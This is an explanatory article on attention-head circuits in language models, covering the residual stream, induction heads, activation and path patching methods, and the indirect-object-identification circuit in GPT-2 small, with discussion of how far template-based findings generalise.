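# Attention-head circuits in language models and how far findings from hand-built prompts generalise

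## Attention heads, the residual stream and circuits

A circuit in a language model is a small set of internal components, and the connections between them, that produces one particular behaviour. Many of the best-known circuits consist of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, but nobody writes the steps by hand, so researchers have to work them out afterwards.

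The standard example of an attention-head circuit comes from GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. They used sentences that a program generated from 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects. Researchers disagree about how far such a finding extends beyond its templates. Both the finding and the disagreement depend on how a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most language models since, turns text into a prediction.

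### From tokens to logits

A transformer works on tokens rather than words. A tokenizer first cuts the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2. Common words are single tokens, rarer ones break into pieces, and a space before a word usually counts as part of the token. For example, the name Ralph is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Such splits can misalign two prompts that are being compared position by position, so Wang and colleagues filled their templates only with single-token words.

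From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. This score is the entry's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z_a - z_b = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

The identity on the right explains a common measure in circuit research, the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If the difference between "Mary" and "John" is 0, the model gives the two names equal probability; if it is 3, "Mary" is about twenty times as probable. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that promotes names in general after "to", leaves the difference unchanged. The measure also leaves out every other word, so the difference can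 be large even when both names are improbable. Wang and colleagues report the probability of the correct name alongside it.

### The residual stream

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which token it is and where it stands. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which makes 144 heads and twelve MLP layers. With $x$ for the stream as it enters a layer, the layer performs two updates:

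$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the stream at the final position into logits.

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream's vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128, so different heads can write to different parts of the stream without interfering.

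An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers (the layer's neurons) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. Only attention heads move information between positions. When GPT-2 small predicts the word after "gave a drink to", the fact that Mary appeared near the start must have reached the last position through heads, so heads are the natural place to start on such a task. A less principled reason to start there was that Elhage and colleagues had made little headway with MLP layers, although these hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

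### What one attention head computes

A head's work splits into two parts: how much to draw from each earlier position, and what to copy from there. For the position $i$ that it writes to, the head computes a query, $x_i W_Q$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it computes a key, $x_j W_K$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the attention weights as

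$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $d_h$ is the dimension of the head. The weights are positive and sum to one over $j$. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a position when its weight there is large. Two further matrices, value and output, govern the content that the head adds to the stream at position $i$:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O.$$

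The four matrices act only in pairs, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. The QK matrix determines where the head reads from, and the OV matrix determines what it writes as a result. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to record all the attention weights, then runs it again with those weights frozen. If the model has no MLP layers and normalisation is ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because a head is nonlinear only in that its attention weights depend on the tokens.

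The split between the QK and OV parts causes visible errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep", and so raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK part depends on "keep" and the current word, and the OV part depends on "keep" and the word to be predicted. Neither part depends on all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their one-layer models.

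### From a sum to a graph

Since every component adds to the stream, the final stream is a sum with one term per component, and multiplication by $W_U$ preserves the sum. Ferrando and colleagues write it out, with $x_0$ for the token's starting vector:

$$\text{logits} = x_0 W_U + \sum_{l,h} \text{head}_{l,h}\, W_U + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}_l\, W_U.$$

Each head therefore has a definite direct share of any logit difference. Subtracting the "John" column of $W_U$ from the "Mary" column and taking the dot product with the head's output at the last position gives the head's share of the difference between those two logits. Layer normalisation complicates this a little because it rescales the stream before each component and again before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on the whole stream. The shares add up exactly only if one treats that scale as a constant.

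A head also has an indirect influence, because it changes the input to later components. That input is also a sum, so a researcher can alter one earlier head's term and leave the rest alone. This allows a model to be drawn as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP layers, plus the input and the logits, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) counts 158 nodes and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. There are so many edges because a head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each earlier component has a separate edge into each.

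Researchers choose how finely to divide a model into nodes. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component its own node at each token position, and the graph for the Mary-and-John prompts grows to nearly 600,000 edges. Most possible edges probably carry little information. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested 28,512 possible head-to-head connections in GPT-2 and kept 1,051 as statistically significant.

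A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) requires that it connect the inputs to the logits, and Wang and colleagues require that it be responsible for some behaviour. The architecture determines the full graph, which is the same for any text, but a circuit is a hypothesis about which part of the graph performs a given task. Researchers test that hypothesis by switching off the rest of the graph and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. In practice they define the task by a set of prompts, so any claim about a circuit is also about those prompts.

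### Two heads that continue a pattern

The simplest circuit that needs heads to work together continues a repeated sequence. After A B … A, it predicts B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where A is "cat" and B is "sat".

The first of the two heads is a previous-token head, in an earlier layer. At each position it attends to the token just before and copies information about that token forward, so at "sat" it records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "cat". The other head, the induction head, is in a later layer and acts at the second "cat", where the model has to predict the next token. Its query there encodes "cat", and its keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is "sat", which follows the first "cat", rather than the first "cat" itself. The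 induction head attends to "sat", and its OV matrix raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The model therefore predicts "sat", and at the next position the same two heads produce "on".

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, since the output of one head enters the key of another. It takes at least two layers, because in a one-layer model the head computes its keys before any head has recorded at "sat" which token came before it.

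The mechanism works for any A and B, without a stored list of phrases. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that is then repeated. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on knowledge of which words usually go together.

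GPT-2 small has both previous-token heads and induction heads. The label 4.11 means head 11 of layer 4, with both counts starting from zero. Wang and colleagues identified 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads while tracing the Mary-and-John behaviour, and the same two had the highest previous-token scores of all 144 heads on random tokens. Wang and colleagues also found induction heads, including 5.5 and 6.9. Four years later, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranked 4.11 first among the heads that write into the keys of each of the five induction heads it identified. For this small circuit, at least, evidence from the Mary-and-John task, random tokens and a map of the whole model points to 4.11.

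Induction can involve more heads than the two-head account describes. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug behind one of their diagrams, and the corrected figure showed that two induction heads in their two-layer model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's growing accuracy as a text goes on. They had strong causal evidence for this only in small attention-only models, and their evidence for large models was correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a causal test in somewhat larger models, on a narrower task. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences, while a model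 of 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of other heads at random made little difference.

### Circuits of heads and circuits of features

The term "circuit" came to language models from image recognition, where it described connections between finer-grained units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and used its weights to trace how early line and curve detectors combine into better curve detectors, and how a dog-head detector draws on detectors for eyes, snout and fur. The nodes of their circuits were features, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to something recognisable. A single neuron does not always correspond to a single feature. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons have five meanings each,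 the connection between them represents 25 possible pairs of meanings.

The architecture doesn't restrict a head to one job either. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) object to using heads and neurons as nodes for this reason, and build their circuits from features instead. A common way to get such features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this extra network may be unnecessary for MLP layers. Plain neurons gave equally sparse circuits, and about 100 of them were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. That result doesn't address the objection to heads. Heads have the practical advantage that they come with the model,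 so everyone who studies GPT-2 small has the same 144. But a head's role on one set of prompts may be only a fraction of what it does.

Researchers have experimented on language models with matched prompts since at least 2020, when Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues published *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their running example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. Changing "nurse" to "man" reverses the preference. To find which components carry the effect, they kept the original prompt and set one component at a time to the value it takes under the changed prompt. In a related test on sentences about pairs of occupations, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as intervening on all of them. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra of attention heads for toy models with at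 most two layers and no MLPs. Wang and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2022, when they narrowed Vig's kind of intervention to chosen connections and applied it to a complete model.

Researchers have used templates in this method from the start. The nurse sentence is one of 2,873 that Vig and colleagues made from 17 templates and 169 professions. The comparison needs pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, and templates make such pairs easy to produce. How do researchers get from a graph of 32,491 edges to a circuit of 26 heads? And what can they conclude from a circuit found with a handful of sentence frames about the same request in other words, about ordinary text, and about other models?

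## How activation patching and path patching locate heads

Researchers narrow 32,491 edges to a few dozen heads by replacing a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measuring how much the model's answer changes. This is activation patching, which some papers call interchange intervention or causal tracing. The two prompts, an original and a counterfactual, must differ only in something the task depends on. For the Mary-and-John sentence, the counterfactual could replace "John gave a drink to" with "Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer to "John".

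The experiment then takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and store every component's activation.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt and store its activations too.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite one component's output with the value stored from the other prompt. Everything after that component computes as usual.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the counterfactual prompt for the third run and score the patch by how much of the logit difference (LD) it restores:

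$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}.$$

Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3 on the original prompt and trails by 3 on the counterfactual one. If restoring one head's output brings the difference up to −1.5, that head recovers 1.5 of the 6-point gap, so its score is 0.25. Researchers repeat this for every head and average over many pairs of prompts. In late 2026, *PatchLens*, which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, still described the method as two prompts and three runs, which researchers sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs.

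A patch can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. A head that promotes names in general has much the same output on both prompts, so patching it changes little. The heads a search can find therefore depend on the choice of counterfactual.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The third run can go in either direction. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into the original run. If this breaks the right answer, the original activation was necessary for it. Denoising puts an original activation into the counterfactual run. If this brings back the original answer, the activation was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two tests are not symmetric and use two small hypothetical circuits to show why.

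In the AND case, a late head C writes the answer only if two earlier heads, A and B, both supply their signals. Noising any one of the three breaks the answer, so noising finds all of them. Denoising only A or only B doesn't restore the answer, because the other still has its counterfactual value. Of the three heads, only C restores the answer when denoised alone.

In the OR case, C needs a signal from only one of A and B. Noising either A or B alone doesn't change the answer because the other still supplies the signal, so noising finds only C. Denoising finds all three, since restoring any one of them restores the answer.

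Real models contain both arrangements. A head that relies on an earlier head resembles the AND case, and redundant heads resemble the OR case. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that contribute most to writing the name "Mary", the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Anyone judging those three heads by a necessity test would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

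A test of sufficiency can also mislead, because it can miss components the model needs. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If the counterfactual prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the model can't do the task without the head, because the neuron's stored value already reflects the head's output. Denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit that carries all the needed information, but finding the rest takes noising.

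### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers who want to remove a head's information have to put something in its place. The usual choices are these:

| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the head writes | Nothing from the head |
| Mean | The head's average output over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across the set |
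| Resampling | The head's output on another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share |

Setting a head's output to zero isn't neutral, because later components may depend on its average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this and found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set. The choice of reference set matters because every Mary-and-John prompt repeats a name. An average over such prompts would still carry the information that some name is repeated, which is part of the solution. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

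Resampling replaces a head's output with a vector the head produced on another prompt, so later components are less likely to receive an input unlike any in training. But it adds information as well as removing it. For example, if the other prompt favours "John", the patch pushes the model towards "John".

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of replacement outputs can matter. GPT-2 small completes prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-" with a second number 88.1% of the time. Replacing all the heads' outputs with ones computed after adding random noise to the number cut this to 26.9%, but using outputs from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.1%. The noise removed both the number's value and the information that it was a number, whereas the swap changed only the value. The swap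 is therefore better for finding heads that use the value, because noise also picks out heads that only help the model recognise a number. For this reason, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the type of ablation may change which circuit a researcher recovers for the same model and task.

### Total and direct effects

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, which combines its direct effect on the logits with its effect through later heads. These two effects can differ greatly in size. In an example with invented numbers, heads A and B both act at the last position, and B's query depends on A's output. On the original prompt the logit difference is 4.0, of which A contributes 0.5, B 2.5 and the rest of the model 1.0. Replacing A's output with its counterfactual output lowers A's own contribution by 0.4, to 0.1, and B's by 1.6, to 0.9.

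| Run on the original prompt | A | B | Rest | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | – |
| A patched, B recomputed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 (total effect) |
| A patched, B held at its original output | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 (direct effect) |
| A patched only in what B's query receives | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 (effect through B) |

Four fifths of A's total effect of 2.0 comes from its influence on B, although the total alone makes A look like a head that writes the answer. The total effect can also understate the direct effect. If B compensated for the loss of A by rising to 2.8, the total effect would be only 0.1, even though the direct effect would still be 0.4. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this example because it is linear, unlike a real model.

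Path patching separates these effects. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, the researcher chooses a sender head and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the original and counterfactual prompts and store all activations.
2. Start a new run on the original prompt. Set the sender's output to its counterfactual value, and freeze every other head at its original output.
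3. Recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation in this run, so that the sender's change can travel through them.
4. Record the value that each receiver would take given these inputs.
5. Run the original prompt a final time with the receivers set to the recorded values and everything else computed normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. In the example above, choosing the final residual stream as the receiver gives A's direct effect of 0.4, and choosing B's query gives 1.6. A direct effect here is one that passes through no other head, though it may pass through MLP layers. This definition suited Wang and colleagues, who were studying heads and did not try to explain the MLP layers.

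Later papers sometimes use the name "path patching" for a different procedure. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) apply path patching to pairs of heads in current models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They change the sender, record the receiver's resulting value, and insert that value into a second run, but they describe no step that freezes the heads in between. Without that step, a pair's score also includes the sender's influence through other heads, so it is not comparable with a score from Wang and colleagues' algorithm.

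### Searching backward from the logits

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the behaviour backwards from the model's output. They first made the final residual stream the receiver and tried each head in turn as the sender, always at the last position. A few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. The researchers then made those heads the receivers and looked for earlier heads that influenced them.

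Each round has to consider a head's queries, keys and values separately, but reasoning about the task narrowed the search. The first group of heads appeared to copy whatever name they attended to, so their values needed no further explanation. Their keys at "Mary" were also unpromising because "Mary" comes before any name has been repeated, so the residual stream there probably holds little information about which name is the answer. That left the queries at the last position, and patching into them revealed a second group of heads. For that group the values mattered most, and no head had a significant direct effect on the queries. In a later round, patching into the keys of the induction heads revealed the previous-token heads.

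Patching locates a head without showing what the head computes. After each round, therefore, Wang and colleagues examined the new heads in other ways. For the first group they made three checks:

- **Attention patterns.** On average the heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name.
- **Projection onto the answer.** Over 500 examples, a head's direct contribution to a name's logit, computed with the unembedding matrix, correlated at more than 0.81 with the attention the head paid to the name.
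- **Copy scores.** This check simulates perfect attention to a name. It takes the residual stream at the name after the first MLP layer, multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and converts the result to logits. The copy score is the share of cases in which the same name is among the top five tokens. All three heads that write the answer scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head.

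The copy score complements the patching results because it leaves out the QK part of the head. Even if the head attends to the right name for a reason specific to the templates, the score still shows that the head copies names.

Researchers have to make judgements throughout the search, such as how large an effect must be to count and which input to pursue. The search is also slow, so later methods use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once.

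### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues' algorithm tests one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to test a complete hypothesis about which paths through a model matter. The hypothesis divides all paths from input to output into important and unimportant ones. The test feeds the original prompt to the important paths and a counterfactual prompt to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. This reverses the usual experiment, in which researchers patch the component of interest and expect a change.

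The difficulty is that paths share components, so a component may need one value for one path and a different value for another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by copying shared components until every path has its own copy of the input. A model with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ and a residual stream computes

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

It has four paths, and the expanded version has four inputs:

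$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

$G_T$ equals $G$ when all four places hold the same prompt. To test the claim that the second layer does not use the first layer's output, we put the counterfactual prompt in $x_3$ and the original prompt in the other three places.

The average unexplained effect is the mean distance between the model's output and the output of this patched version. Dividing it by the effect of replacing the prompt on every path gives a score:

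$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average unexplained effect}}{\text{average total effect}}.$$

A score of 0% means the hypothesis does no better than the claim that no path matters, and 100% means it matches the model on every prompt. Because the distance is never negative, overshooting on one prompt can't cancel undershooting on another.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the two-head account of induction in a two-layer attention-only model on ordinary web text. The account describes a real mechanism, but allowing only its paths explained 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads contributed. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%, and letting the induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The figure reached 73.5% when the researchers also accounted for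 one head's tendency to promote certain words, such as names, simply because those words have appeared before.

A hypothesis can also score highly while leaving out heads that the model uses. If five identical heads decide an answer by majority vote, a hypothesis that includes any three of them scores 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence that a hypothesis is sufficient, not that it is complete. They also limit their claims to the prompts they tested, because a path that contributes nothing on one set of prompts may be important on another.

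### How prompts and metrics change the result

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the results of a search depend on its settings. They patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 Mary-and-John prompts, restoring each head's original output in a run on the altered prompt. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads found to have a positive effect on the logit difference were 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9. When they instead replaced both names in the opening clause with random names, the heads found to have a positive effect were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

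Only head 9.9 is on both lists. All seven heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so each search correctly identified members of the circuit but found only a small part of it. Changing the second "John" changes which name is repeated, which exposes heads that track repetition, while changing the opening names exposes heads that carry the names themselves. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several such changes. Heimersheim and Nanda add that narrow changes are best for exploring what each head responds to, while a test of a finished circuit should vary everything the circuit is supposed to depend on.

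Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda found that this can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task. On normal prompts, the heads that write the answer give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise on the second "John", they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention recovered the whole logit difference after a word swap but only about half of it after noise. When GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, noise and word swaps identified mostly different heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, since every run then uses an ordinary sentence.

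The choice of metric can also affect which heads are found. Two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the model's score for the correct name. Zhang and Nanda found both when they measured the logit difference, but missed 11.10 when they measured the probability of the correct name. In the counterfactual run, the correct name from the original prompt had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to count as found. When they replaced all the names with random ones, that probability was 0.0005 and neither head could be detected.

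Heimersheim and Nanda also object that probabilities are not linear in the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when a patch switches the model from one answer to the other. They trust the logit difference most, but it too can give a false positive. The model favours the wrong name in the counterfactual run, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like a partial recovery of the right answer. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

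### Patching part of an activation

An activation usually carries several kinds of information, so some researchers patch only one direction in it. If $a$ is a component's activation on the prompt under study, $a'$ its activation on the other prompt and $v$ a vector of length one, the patched activation is

$$a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction $v$ by training it until the patch changes the model's answer in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can produce this change without representing anything the model normally uses.

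Their simplest case is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third value, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is normally zero. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 5, as if the first two values had carried the input. This happens because the patch uses the difference in the first value between the two inputs to make the second value nonzero.

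Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 to carry information about which of the two names comes first. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the logit difference, whereas replacing the MLP's entire activation increased the difference by 8%. Once they took out the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, patching along the rest removed only 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8 removed 140.7%, so the wrong name then had the higher logit on average. That direction kept nearly all of its effect under a similar check. They concluded that the residual-stream direction was genuine and the MLP direction was an illusion.

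Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. They apply the same check to the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Only 20% of the effect remains after they remove the part that doesn't affect the output, so the right answer fails the check too. They also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in just 4.2% of cases, and conclude that the search found no relevant structure there. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

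The reply shows that failing this check is not enough to call a direction an illusion. It does not explain why patching a single direction in the MLP has such an effect when replacing the whole activation does not. That contrast is a better reason to distrust the direction than the failed check. Patching a head's entire output avoids having to choose a direction.

Wu and colleagues also trained a direction on each head of layer 8 separately, and no single head could change the model's answer. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had identified, together changed it in less than 20% of cases, compared with about 48% for the output of the whole attention layer. A head that fails to change the answer may still contribute to it, but the result suggests that the information about name order is spread over more of the layer than the two heads that stand out under path patching.

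## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues call the task of completing such sentences with the recipient's name indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small does it well. Over 100,000 generated prompts, it preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The right name's probability among all possible continuations averaged 49%.

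A simple procedure solves the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

This procedure does not depend on who gives and who receives. It works because the giver is the only person the sentence names twice, and it fails if the prompt repeats Mary too. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small carries out roughly these steps with 26 attention heads in seven classes. They assign each head to one position in the sentence, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Mean-ablating all other heads leaves 87% of the logit difference.

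| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | Supplies the same information by another route |
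| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | Makes up for missing name movers |

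### Heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues started from the output and used counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and none was the obvious answer. Path-patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 directly into the final residual stream sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

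Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to "Mary" and have copy scores above 95%, which is evidence that they copy names. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names but write in the opposite direction. When the researchers flipped the sign of these two heads' OV matrices, the attended name was among the top five tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers speculated that negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

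### How the name movers avoid John

To find what directs the name movers' attention to the right name, Wang and colleagues path-patched earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so these S-inhibition heads normally keep attention off "John".

From the final "to", the S-inhibition heads give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John", yet they change how much the name movers attend to the first. They could do this by passing on the repeated name itself, a token signal that would make the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears. They could also pass on the place where that name first appeared, a position signal that would make the name movers attend less to that place whatever name is there.

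To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered prompts, recorded the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, and inserted these into a run on the original prompt. Random names in the same arrangement preserve the position signal but make the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the two names in the opening clause reverses the position signal and preserves the token signal. Making Mary the giver reverses both. Combinations of these changes give six conditions, and the researchers summarised the results with a formula:

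$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the reversed one. The table below compares the formula with the measurements. The short prompts illustrate where the inserted outputs come from, using Anna and Paul as the random names.

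| Source of the inserted outputs | $S_{\text{pos}}$ | $S_{\text{tok}}$ | Formula | Measured | Measured minus formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 3.55 | 0.25 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul gave | 1 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.45 | 0.14 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | 1 | −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 0.45 |
| John and Mary … John gave | −1 | 1 | −1.32 | −0.99 | 0.33 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul gave | −1 | 0 | −2.31 | −1.96 | 0.35 |
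| Mary and John … Mary gave | −1 | −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 | 0.14 |

The position signal matters more than the token signal. Reversing only the token signal leaves "Mary" ahead by 1.77, whereas reversing only the position signal puts "John" ahead by 0.99. Reversing both makes the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, and the wrong name then leads by almost as much as the right one normally does.

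The two effects are also nearly additive. Reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 with the original name, 4.41 with a random name and 4.93 with the reversed name, against 4.62 in the formula. But the formula is too low in all six rows, by an average of 0.28, or about 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues give 7%). A least-squares fit to the six measurements yields the same two coefficients plus a constant of 0.28, which the formula leaves out. Including it reduces the average error to about 0.10. The constant suggests that some part of the model outside the four patched heads slightly favours the right name.

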